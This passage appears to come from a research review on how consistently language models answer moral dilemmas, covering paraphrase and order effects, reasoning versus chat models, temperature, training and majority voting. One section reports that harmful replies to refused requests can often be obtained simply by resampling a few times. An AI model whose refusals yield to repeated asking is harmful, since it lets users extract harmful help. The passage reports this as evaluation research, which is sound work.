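Here p̄ is the rate of one decision at each level of stakes, and the average is over the five levels. D is 1 if the model always makes the same decision at a given level and 0 if it is split evenly. Because p̄ combines all five paraphrases, the low scores don't establish the researchers' conclusion that the same prompt gives opposite verdicts about half the time. If a model always answered "yes" to two paraphrases and "no" to the other three, p̄ would be 0.4 and D only 0.04, although no prompt got two different answers.

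The paper's separate score for stability across paraphrases can be used to distinguish the effect of wording from run-to-run variation. In this scenario, Llama scored 0.15 for decisiveness and 0.59 for stability. These figures imply that run-to-run variation made up about 81% of the variance in its single decisions, and wording about 19%. Two runs of an identical prompt would differ about 34% of the time, compared with 42% if each run used a randomly chosen paraphrase.

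Whether wording or run-to-run noise matters more therefore varies by case. Wording matters more when a model is nearly certain of its answer to each version of a prompt, as Claude was in its most extreme case. It also appears to matter more in Lee's value dilemmas, where the models rarely changed their answers on a retest. Noise matters more when a model is close to undecided on most versions, as Llama was about data policy.

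### Whether reasoning models resist irrelevant changes

In the insider-trading scenario, the reasoning-trained models GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused under every wording, as did Claude 4 Sonnet. The three models produced no violations in a combined 27,000 runs of the altered versions. Reasoning may have little to do with this apparently strong resistance to irrelevant changes. Claude also refused at a temperature of zero, a setting unavailable with extended thinking, so its thinking was presumably off. Libert and colleagues add that the models may have learned to recognise this well-known test, since every version kept its basic structure.

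The new scenarios show no sign of a general advantage for reasoning models. The largest gap between paraphrases was 77 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, and 73 points for Llama 3.3, a generalist chat model. The paper does not report how much reasoning each model did, so its results can't show whether more reasoning would have reduced these gaps.

*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) allows a small direct comparison between OpenAI's reasoning-trained GPT-OSS-20B and two small generalist models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered questions about four scenarios, such as whether to lie to a mother with dementia who asks for her dead husband. The questions came in three versions for each of three schools of thought: deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express. With the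 help of Google's Gemini and human annotators, the researchers turned the replies into logical statements, then looked for contradictions between pairs of replies within the same school.

| Model | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | All contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 36 (14%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 10 of 36 (28%) |
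| Mistral-7B | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 4 of 36 (11%) |

The paper's headline figure of 78% is the average of the three models on the dementia scenario under deontology, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Across all scenarios and schools of ethics, 18% of pairs conflicted. GPT-OSS, the reasoning-trained model, did better than one generalist model and about as well as the other, Mistral. Those two differed by one pair, which is too small to show a real difference.

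The study is also weak evidence about wording. Each model answered each prompt only once, so some of the contradictions could be run-to-run noise. The versions differ in moral content as well. One question about the mother describes lying to her as a violation of a universal duty, while another describes telling her the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both end with "Is this morally correct?", where "this" refers to the lie in the first question and to telling the truth in the second.

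What counts as a contradiction is also debatable. In Nokhiz and colleagues' worked example, both of Llama's replies say the lie may be compassionate and avoid a firm verdict. The researchers find a conflict because one reply makes the answer depend on motives and consequences, and the other on weighing honesty against harm. Many readers would see these as two ways of making the same point.

### Reasoning and the order of the options

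*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* also has evidence about order. Its researchers gave models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. They defined consistency as the share of dilemmas in which a model saves the same group when the two options swap places. They also measured utility, which is 1 if a model always saves the larger group and 0 if it always saves the smaller one. They found the two measures were highly correlated.

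There is a simple reason for this. A model that always picks option A saves the larger group half the time, so its utility is 0.5 and its consistency is 0. To save the larger group nearly every time, it has to choose the same people in both orders. If every dilemma with unequal groups counts equally and U is the utility, then on those dilemmas:

consistency ≥ 2U − 1

Asking models to reason before deciding, rather than explain afterwards, raised average utility from 0.64 to 0.79. The lowest possible average consistency therefore rose from 0.28 to 0.58. Actual consistency may not have risen, because a model with low utility can still be consistent if it reliably saves the smaller group.

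The study also compared six reasoning-trained models with similar standard models, which it asked to reason before deciding. Utility was higher in the reasoning-trained model in all six pairs:

| Standard model and its reasoning-trained counterpart | Utility, standard → reasoning-trained | Lowest possible consistency, standard → reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and R1 Llama 8B | 0.58 → 0.87 | 0.16 → 0.74 |
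| Llama 3.1 70B and R1 Llama 70B | 0.74 → 0.99 | 0.48 → 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ 32B | 0.77 → 0.93 | 0.54 → 0.86 |
| Qwen 3 30B, thinking off and on | 0.92 → 0.94 | 0.84 → 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.88 → 0.92 |
| Qwen 3 32B, thinking off and on | 0.95 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 1.00 |

The order of the options can have changed at most about 2% of the larger R1 Llama's choices between unequal groups. The gains were large for the older Llama and Qwen models but small for DeepSeek and Qwen 3, which already saved the larger group over 90% of the time without trained reasoning.

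The researchers sampled the reasoning-trained models at a temperature of 0.6 and the standard ones at 1.0, so less random sampling could explain some of the difference. The formula also doesn't cover groups of equal size, where counting lives can't settle the choice. A boy against an elderly man is a closer case than one person against five, and a model that has learned to count people reliably may still choose between the boy and the man by the order in which the prompt lists them.

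## Why reasoning could widen or narrow the spread of answers

A generalist chat model that answers "yes" or "no" draws its verdict from one set of token probabilities, which barely changes between runs, whereas a reasoning-trained model's verdict also depends on the chain it happens to write first. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, write this process as x → z → y, where x is the prompt, z is the chain and y is the answer. The probability of an answer is then an average over all the chains the model could write, weighted by how likely each one is:

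p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

A model can therefore be nearly certain of its answer at the end of every chain and still give different answers on different runs.

### Variation within and between chains

Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and let q be the probability of A after a particular chain. Counting A as 1 and B as 0, the law of total variance splits the variance of the answer into two parts:

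Var(answer) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q)

The first part is the average variance that remains once the chain is fixed. The second comes from differences between chains. Two-run disagreement is twice the total. In these invented examples, each chain leads to the answer it favours 99% of the time:

| | Probability of A | Variance within chains | Variance between chains | Two-run disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
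| Contested case, 70% of chains favour A | 70% | 0.010 | 0.202 | 0.42 |
| Easy case, practically all chains favour A | 99% | 0.010 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Easy case, direct answer without a chain | 90% | 0.090 (no chain) | – | 0.18 |

On the contested case, 95% of the variance lies between chains. Someone who reads only one chain would see a firm argument for one side and no sign that three runs in ten produce an argument for the other.

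### Easy and contested cases

A chain could turn a 90% preference into a 99% one by working like a vote. Suppose the model weighs five independent considerations and follows the majority:

| Chance that each consideration favours A | Chance that the majority favours A | Two-run disagreement, one consideration → five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 0.18 → 0.02 |
| 70% | 84% | 0.42 → 0.27 |
| 55% | 59% | 0.50 → 0.48 |

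Voting reduces variation in every row, though hardly at all on the closest case. Reasoning can increase variation only if the direct answer is more settled than the arguments. Suppose a chat model has learned to answer "no" to a dilemma 97% of the time, but a reasoning-trained model finds arguments on both sides and ends 30% of its chains with "yes". Disagreement is then 0.06 for the chat model and 0.42 for the reasoning-trained model. Real chains also differ from votes because their steps aren't independent. Each token depends on the text before it, so an early lean towards one side may carry through to the end.

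This suggests that reasoning should reduce variation on easy cases and increase it on contested ones where the direct answer was firm. The moral experiments support this hypothesis only in part. It fits Himmelreich's finding that o3-mini always pulled the lever but was split over the footbridge, where GPT-4o never recommended the push. It fits less well with Huang's tests of two small models with thinking on and off, because thinking made their verdicts vary slightly less even on close dilemmas, as the voting example would predict. GPT-4o's variation on the trolley problem also doesn't match the "easy case" above well, since much of it came from refusals.

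The hypothesis also needs a separate measure of which cases are contested, such as how evenly people divide on them. If a case counted as contested whenever a model's reasoning chains reached different answers, the prediction could never be wrong.

### The temperature confound

Reasoning-trained and chat models may also differ in how much their answers vary because researchers cannot always run them at the same temperature. Suppose two models would both choose A over B 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. A researcher requests a temperature of zero from both, but only the chat model's provider applies it, and the reasoning-trained model still runs at 1. The chat model then answers A on practically every run, while two runs of the reasoning-trained model differ 42% of the time, entirely because of the temperature settings.

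A study can easily request a temperature that a reasoning model does not apply. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models on graduate economics problems, requesting a temperature of zero throughout, and checked how providers handled the request. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, lists temperature as unsupported for the reasoning models. OpenAI's own interface returns an error. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, accepts the same request without a warning. According to DeepSeek's documentation, setting a temperature for its reasoning model causes no error and has no effect.

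Akimitsu's own tests are weaker evidence than the documentation. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 gave a normal six-token answer when the requested temperature was 1.5, but it might have done so even if the setting had applied. DeepSeek-R1, asked the same question twice at temperature zero, reached the same answer by different derivations, and the number of reasoning tokens differed by about 13%. Numerical noise can cause such differences even when the temperature really is zero. The study also accessed R1 through other companies' servers, which may not handle temperature the way DeepSeek's do.

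The restriction may not apply when an OpenAI model's reasoning is off. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, varied the temperature of GPT-5.4-nano with its reasoning effort set to "none", and its answers varied more as the temperature rose. Its thinking modes, like Claude's, may therefore be hard to compare at the same temperature.

The two reasoning-trained models in O'Doherty and colleagues' ranking study, o3-mini and R1, come from the two families with these restrictions, so a low temperature in a study like theirs might reduce variation only in the chat models' answers. But temperature cannot explain every gap. GPT-4o's answers to the trolley problem varied widely in Himmelreich's experiment, so its temperature was evidently not zero when it refused to recommend the push. Temperature also has little effect when nearly all the probability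 is on one answer, as Brousse and Radpour found with Llama's ability ratings.

### Does longer reasoning spread answers out?

Some of the best evidence for widening comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They divided models' errors into bias, which is a consistent tendency towards a wrong answer, and variance, which is inconsistency between runs:

error = bias² + variance

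error-incoherence = variance / error

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 samples per question or task. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer.

This does not necessarily mean the answers varied more, because error-incoherence is variance divided by error. If reasoning cut a model's error from 0.40 to 0.10 and its variance from 0.10 to 0.05, incoherence would double from 25% to 50% while the variance halved. The ratio also requires a correct answer, which a moral dilemma may not have. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues instead used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) to measure how much the replies varied in meaning. This variation also rose with the average length of reasoning.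 Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently on nearly every run.

Harder questions take longer to reason about, so difficulty could explain these patterns. To check, the researchers split the samples for each science question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had higher incoherence but similar accuracy. This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model may reason for longer because it keeps switching between answers. Incoherence fell when the researchers gave models larger reasoning budgets.

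Ghosal and colleagues lengthened models' reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish its chain. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. For a small model trained on R1's output, they also sampled several answers after each added "Wait" and found that the answers became more varied. These answers all followed the same chain, so this is variation within chains, which was negligible in the contested example. The result comes from mathematics problems and a model forced to continue, so it may not apply to chains of natural length.

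Akimitsu's test on economics problems is more relevant to contested cases. Each problem came with and without an irrelevant passage, and each model answered every version five times. The passage lowered accuracy by similar amounts in models with and without reasoning. With the passage, models that reason by default changed their answers between runs slightly more often, while models with no reasoning mode did so slightly less often because they tended to repeat the same wrong answer. The effects are small, at roughly one extra change in every 13 sets of five runs for the reasoning models and one fewer in every 12 for the others, of which there are only five. Because Akimitsu compares each model with itself, temperature differences between models could affect the size of these effects but could not alone explain why they go in opposite directions.

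### Reasoning effort and simulated survey answers

Kumagae and Kaneko found a shift in the other direction. They had language models answer 100 survey questions as people with given characteristics, such as women in their thirties, and compared the simulated respondents with real ones from two US surveys. Their off-support ratio measures how far the most unusual simulated respondents are from the nearest real person, relative to the usual distances between real people. A ratio above 1 means some simulated respondents have combinations of answers unlike any real person's. A ratio below 1, together with poor coverage of the real population, means they cluster around typical profiles, which Kumagae and Kaneko call contraction.

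| Model and change | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, effort from none to high | 0.990 → 0.917 | 1.189 → 1.020 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, temperature from 1.0 to 0.1 | 0.990 → 0.939 | 1.189 → 1.136 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, effort from low to high | 1.003 → 0.902 | 1.163 → 1.060 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, temperature from 1.0 to 0.1 | 1.003 → 0.970 | 1.163 → 1.161 |

In all four comparisons, increasing reasoning lowered the ratio more than sharply reducing the temperature did. Part of this drop may reflect greater realism, because GPT-5.4-nano's simulated respondents also covered the real population better at high effort, and clustering alone would usually make coverage worse. The ratio measures spread across different simulated people, so a model could give every person the same typical answers and still vary when asked to play one of them twice.

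### What training does to the spread

Reasoning training could also change the spread of answers before the model writes any chain of thought. According to *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), several earlier studies found that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes a model's outputs less diverse. They measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, which falls when a model keeps making the same attempt.

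Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss through three versions of Olmo 3, a small open model. The Think version learned from 2.3 million examples of reasoning by two other models, one of them R1. The Instruct version started from the first stage of Think, then trained on broader material without the reasoning. Both then went through preference training, on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero received only reinforcement learning, as R1-Zero did. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 for every version and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the share of the base model's diversity that remained after each stage, averaged over 15 tasks:

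| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Most of Think's loss of diversity came from imitating two models' reasoning, and reinforcement learning restored a little of it. The effect of reinforcement learning depends on the task, which may explain the apparent conflict with the earlier studies. On school mathematics, where there is one correct answer to reward, it reduced the Instruct version's diversity by 37% of the base model's level.

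Karouzos and colleagues also ran Think with its reasoning suppressed. Measured with embeddings, its final answers were about as diverse without reasoning as with it, so the researchers conclude that the loss of diversity is in the model's weights and does not come from writing a chain. But embeddings can miss a change of verdict, since two long replies about the nurse might discuss the same considerations in similar terms and differ only in whether she may lie.

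A second measure suggests that this matters. Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers contradicted each other. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial topics, Think's answers had lost 78% of their diversity in meaning but still contradicted each other more than they agreed, while the reverse was true of Instruct's. The researchers cannot tell whether Think was expressing several defensible views or was incoherent. Either way, the result resembles O'Doherty and colleagues' finding that reasoning-trained models ranked options less consistently, and it comes from two models with the same base and temperature.

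Preference training might explain why a chat model's direct answers are sometimes firmer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the ideal result of training on a reward r while staying close to a base model:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) × exp(β r(x,y))

π_base is the base model's probability for an answer, π* is the probability after training, and β is larger when training allows the model to move further from the base. Suppose a base model is evenly split between two answers and one earns 0.1 more reward. With a β of 10, that answer's probability rises to 73%, and with a β of 50 it rises to 99.3%. So when only a slight majority of raters prefer an answer, the trained model can still give it almost every time.

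Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned three models towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. A chat model with similar training on moral questions could give very steady direct answers, whereas a reward for correct mathematics does not push a model towards either side of a dilemma. This is only a possible explanation, because the experiment used a deliberately one-sided training signal and did not test reasoning, and developers also give reasoning-trained models preference training.

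Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, also found that training a model to reason and having it write out its reasoning can have different effects. Across 60 set-ups, reasoning learned from verifiable rewards made models worse at representing disagreement between human annotators, while prompting chat models to reason made them better at it. Representing other people's disagreement is a different task from answering consistently, but the contrast is a reason to test the effects of training and written reasoning separately.

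### A test that would separate the causes

Olmo 3 would suit such a test because researchers can run it themselves, control its temperature and compare versions built on the same base model. They could choose dilemmas with different levels of human agreement, from near-unanimous to evenly split, and run Olmo 3 Think on them at the same temperature with no reasoning chain, a short one and a long one. They would need to set the chain lengths themselves, because the model may otherwise reason for longer when it doesn't strongly favour one answer.

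With 200 chains per dilemma at each length, a two-run disagreement of 42% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Sampling ten answers after each chain would also separate the variation within chains from the variation between them. Running Instruct on the same dilemmas, and repeating everything at a second temperature, would allow the researchers to compare three explanations:

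| Possible cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Sampling different chains | On contested dilemmas, Think disagrees with itself more when it writes a chain, and most of the variance lies between chains |
| Training | Think and Instruct differ in consistency even when Think writes no chain |
| Temperature | A gap between Think and Instruct appears when their temperatures differ and disappears when they match |

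More than one of these explanations could be true. The results without a chain would also need careful interpretation, because Think was trained to reason before answering, and suppressing the chain departs from that training. Instruct is also an imperfect control, because its training started from a model that could already reason.

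## What variation means for reliability in moral tasks

Whatever makes a model's answers vary, someone who relies on one of them needs to know whether the model would give that answer again (reliability) and whether the answer is defensible (validity). A model can have one without the other. For example, a model that told every nurse, in every run, that she may lie to patients whenever the truth is inconvenient would be perfectly reliable, but its advice would be bad.

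Low reliability limits validity when a question has one right answer. If a model answers "yes" in 71% of runs and "no" in 29%, it can be right at most 71% of the time. But high reliability doesn't guarantee validity, because a model that gives the same answer every time could be wrong every time.

Many moral questions may not have one right answer. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Fifty-two compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, usually from crowdworkers or experts, and 28 tested consistency. Only ten asked whether a verdict fell within the range that reasonable people could accept. Snoswell and colleagues think more papers should use this last test, because reasonable people disagree about many dilemmas. Where "yes" and "no" are both defensible, a model could give each answer half the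 time and never give a bad one, yet be as unreliable as possible.

### The case against variation

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, explain why changeable moral judgements are a problem in people. If someone approves of an act one day and condemns the same act in the same circumstances the next, at most one judgement can be correct. Without an independent way to tell which, there is little reason to trust either. People also treat moral judgements differently from tastes. They don't object when a diner orders pasta one day and pizza the next, but they expect someone who switches sides on capital punishment overnight to have a reason.

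The argument applies even if the model has no values of its own. A verdict that reverses in three runs out of ten doesn't reflect a settled principle that a user could learn and apply to the next case.

Variation also matters for fairness, because like cases should be treated alike. Suppose a hospital used a model to choose between patients who need a kidney. Two patients with identical records could get different decisions because of the random numbers used in sampling. A hospital might reasonably draw lots between patients with equal claims, but everyone would know it was a lottery and the odds would be even. A model's odds may be 71 to 29, and its answer comes with reasons that make the case look as if it was decided on its merits.

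A user normally sees only one of the answers a model might give, but can keep asking until it gives the one they want. If the model answers "no" in 29% of runs, someone hoping for a "no" has a 64% chance of getting at least one in three attempts. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, found this weakness in refusals of harmful requests. Among requests that a model complied with at least once in 20 runs, the median number of attempts needed to get a harmful reply was two.

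Inconsistent moral advice matters mainly when it influences users. In an early study, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice still influenced people's judgements, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence. That version of ChatGPT is now outdated, so the study is little guide to the consistency of current models, but its finding about users may still hold. *Conscience conflict?*, by Hota and Jokinen, cites later research in which people often rated GPT-4o's moral guidance as more trustworthy than that of professional ethicists. If users find a model persuasive but its verdicts vary, which way it sways them depends on chance.

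### How often people change their own answers

People are not perfectly consistent either. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had 288 people judge six dilemmas in which one person's death would save five others, then judge them again six to eight days later. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 as neutral.

| Dilemma | Any change of rating | Switched sides | Moved onto or off the midpoint |
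|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | 30% | 8% | 4% |
| Footbridge | 48% | 10% | 12% |
| Baby | 51% | 12% | 14% |
| Shark | 55% | 16% | 11% |
| Expedition | 55% | 16% | 13% |
| Gas | 56% | 20% | 15% |
| Average | 49% | 14% | 11% |

The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, the same as in an earlier study.

In the footbridge case, 10% of people switched sides between sessions, or 22% counting moves onto or off the midpoint. Two runs of o3-mini on Himmelreich's fully described footbridge gave opposite answers 41% of the time, so the model was less consistent than these people by either count. GPT-4o never recommended the push, so it was more consistent than the people. The comparison is rough because the model had no neutral option and people may have remembered their first answer, although Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between sessions to make that less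 likely.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated questions more often. They asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, with 60 choices in each of three to five sessions. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. If everyone departed at the same rate, two answers from one person would differ between 11% and 32% of the time. These figures include some effects of presentation, because they shuffled the order of the patients and their features.

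An earlier kidney study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), questioned people in ten sessions over two weeks. Statistical models fitted to different sessions made significantly different predictions, which suggests that some people had changed how they weighed the patients' features.

Human inconsistency also complicates validity tests that compare a model's answers with people's. If a person gives their usual answer 80% of the time, a model that always gives that answer will match only 80% of the person's answers. When Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict people's choices, error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

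### Variation as a sign of uncertainty

Some variation may reflect real uncertainty about a hard question. Keswani and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often on choices they found difficult, and when they took more of the patients' features into account. In interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants, when they had to give reasons, changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count. Another came to treat the hours a patient could work as a sign of their quality of life after the transplant. A model's reasoning may vary similarly, with different considerations coming up in different runs.

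Variation on hard cases does not mean that each change has a good reason. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked their participants to judge the dilemmas a third time, those who had changed their judgement between the first two sessions were more likely than others to change it again. Fewer than a fifth of the changes came from people who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind. People who changed their judgement seem more likely to have remained close to undecided than to have found a better argument. A model's variation is more plausibly a sign of uncertainty if it occurs on dilemmas that divide thoughtful people than if it depends on a fictional company's name.

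Himmelreich raises a different concern about consistency. If a model has a default answer that does not depend on the details of a case, it gives that answer to a very large number of people, many of whom may defer to it. He suggests this could be more worrying than a shift in models' moral views.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose 1,000 people ask about the same dilemma, there is a right answer, and the chance that it is "yes" is 71%:

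| Policy | Misled if "yes" is right | Misled if "no" is right | Expected number misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is told "yes" | 0 | 1,000 | 290 |
| 71% are told "yes" and 29% "no" | 290 | 710 | 412 |

Giving everyone the more likely answer misleads fewer people on average, but it carries a 29% risk of misleading everyone. Giving different users different answers avoids that risk and might alert them to the disagreement if they compare answers. But most users will not compare answers, and each gets a one-sided answer under either policy. The case for mixed answers is therefore stronger for society as a whole than for the person asking.

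### Stating the uncertainty in one answer

A model could instead tell every user that the question is contested, set out the main considerations on each side and say which way it leans. For advice, this seems better than giving users different confident verdicts by chance, because everyone would get the same information.

Reporting uncertainty works only if the stated uncertainty is accurate. A reasoning-trained model's confidence after one chain of reasoning could be far too high, because other chains may end in a different verdict. An operator could run the model ten times on the same question and report that seven runs favoured one side. That would show how consistent the model's verdicts are, but a 7–3 split does not mean the majority answer has a 70% chance of being right.

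A balanced answer can also discuss the problem without reaching a verdict, as GPT-4o often did on the trolley problem. It is more useful if it explains what the decision depends on or asks for missing facts, as some of the people interviewed about kidney allocation did. Researchers have rarely tested whether a model can tell when it needs more information. Snoswell and colleagues found only three papers out of 69 that did.

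Some tasks require a decision. A hospital with one donor kidney and two patients who need it has to choose between them, and an automated agent that explains both sides of a dilemma still has to act or decline to act. In those settings, an operator could run the model several times on the same case and pass it to a person if the answers disagree.

### Are models too consistent across dilemmas?

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, argue that models vary too little from one dilemma to another. They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas and used another model to classify more than 600 replies by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment (stage 1) to following universal principles (stage 6). About 86% of the replies were at stage 5 or 6, compared with about 20% in the human distribution they use. The average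 stage ranged only from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem.

Kasat and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation (ICC) above 0.90 for every model and conclude that the models' responses are "logically indistinguishable" across dilemmas. An ICC measures how much of the variance in a set of scores comes from stable differences between the things scored. According to the paper's appendix, the models are the things scored and the dilemmas are treated as raters. The version of the ICC it names ignores differences between the dilemmas' averages. Suppose one model scores 5 on the trolley problem and 3 on the stolen food dilemma, while another scores 6 and 4. Both models score two stages lower on the second dilemma, yet the ICC is 1. A high ICC therefore can't show that models respond the same way to every dilemma.

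This calculation also gives one figure for the whole group of models, so it is unclear where the figures for individual models came from. One chart's caption describes the ICC of DeepSeek-V3.1 as "notably low", which contradicts the claim that every model scored above 0.90.

The comparison with people has even less support. Kasat and colleagues write in another caption that human ICCs are typically well below 0.60, but they give no source, and their reference list contains no study of human ICCs. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report correlations of 0.44 to 0.72 for tests in Kohlberg's tradition, but these are correlations between two sittings of the same test, so they can't show how much people vary between dilemmas.

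The similar average stages are better evidence that the models' style of justification is fairly consistent than that their choices are, since their choices changed between dilemmas. Nearly all replies favoured breaking the rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise dilemmas, and nearly all favoured following it in a dilemma about a doctor telling the truth.

Hota and Jokinen criticise models for the opposite pattern. They ran five open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, ten times on each of six dilemmas and found sharp shifts in moral reasoning from one dilemma to the next, which they see as a lack of moral coherence. Both results could be right, since a model can always appeal to high principles but cite duty in one case and consequences in another. Neither pattern is necessarily a fault. Many thoughtful people give more weight to duty when they have made a promise and more weight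 to consequences when many lives are at risk.

### What a majority vote can and cannot fix

To make answers more consistent between users, an operator can run the model several times on each question and return the most common verdict. In Himmelreich's experiment, o3-mini said "yes" to the described footbridge in 71% of runs. With five runs, the probability of a "yes" majority is:

P = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

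With p = 0.71, P is 0.85. Two users who each get a five-run majority will therefore disagree about 26% of the time, down from 41% with single runs. The benefit depends heavily on how settled the model already is:

| Runs behind each user's answer | Disagreement if 90% of runs agree | If 71% agree | If 55% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 41% | 50% |
| 3 | 5% | 32% | 49% |
| 5 | 2% | 26% | 48% |
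| 11 | under 1% | 13% | 46% |
| 21 | under 1% | 4% | 44% |

Voting across repeated runs helps least on the closest cases. Each extra run also adds computation, which matters for models that write thousands of reasoning tokens per answer.

Voting removes noise but not bias, because it only makes the model's most common answer more common. If "no" were the right answer to the footbridge dilemma, a single run of o3-mini would be right 29% of the time, a five-run majority 15% and a 21-run majority 2%. Repeating one wording also can't correct a bias that the wording creates. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" both to pulling the lever and to leaving it alone, and a majority vote would have kept both answers. Using several wordings, with the options in different orders, can cancel some of these effects, but not a bias that appears in every wording. Averaging can also produce a ranking that appears in none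 of the individual sets of answers.

Voting also moves a model towards the uniform default that worries Himmelreich. If each answer were the majority verdict of 21 runs, about 98% of users would be told to push the man, and none would know that 29% of runs gave a different answer. Reporting the split alongside the verdict would show users the disagreement. Refusals complicate the count, since none of o3's answers to the same prompt had a majority, and "yes" has one only if the operator discards the refusals.

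Setting the temperature to zero, where the provider allows it, is a cheaper way to get more consistent answers. But a reasoning-trained model then follows a single chain of reasoning, which could end in a verdict that most other chains would not reach.

### How many runs an evaluation needs

Researchers who study refusals have repeated prompts more often than most who study moral judgement. Larsen ran four small open models on 876 harmful requests, with 20 runs of each at temperatures from 0 to 1. Depending on the model, the reply changed between refusal, partial help and full compliance on 18% to 28% of requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared smaller samples with the majority of all 20 runs:

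| Runs sampled | Agreement with the 20-run majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 95.1% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% |

These figures somewhat overstate reliability, because each sample is part of the majority it is compared with. Most of the requests were also easy, since Llama refused 83% of the time overall. On 89% of the copyright prompts, where the harm is less clear, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed. Contested moral dilemmas may be more like the copyright requests, so ten runs may not be enough to find a model's usual verdict.

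Scoring can also add noise. Larsen used a language model to classify the replies, and it sometimes gave different labels to identical text. For one model, this happened on 9 of the 154 prompts where all five replies at temperature zero were the same. A study that uses a model to classify moral verdicts should therefore score some replies more than once.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o, on about 225 prompts, running each up to 100 times. Estimates of how often a model failed usually settled only after 20 to 50 runs. Models that looked similar with three runs per prompt had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

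Short tests are more likely to miss rare failures on particular prompts. If a model fails on a prompt in 5% of runs, a test of three runs has an 86% chance of showing no failures, compared with 8% for a test of 50 runs. Broadwater concludes that short tests systematically underestimate failure rates, but if runs are independent, the expected share of failures is the same in three runs as in 100.

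The number of runs needed therefore depends on the research question. If 71% of a model's answers to a single dilemma are "yes", the margin of error is about 28 points with ten runs, 13 with 50 and 9 with 100. A researcher who only wants to know how often two runs of a model disagree, on average, can run each dilemma twice and use many more dilemmas. With 400 dilemmas and an average disagreement of 41%, the margin of error would be about five points. This design would suit a general comparison between reasoning-trained and generalist chat models, but identifying the dilemmas on which a model's answers are split would take dozens of runs of each one.
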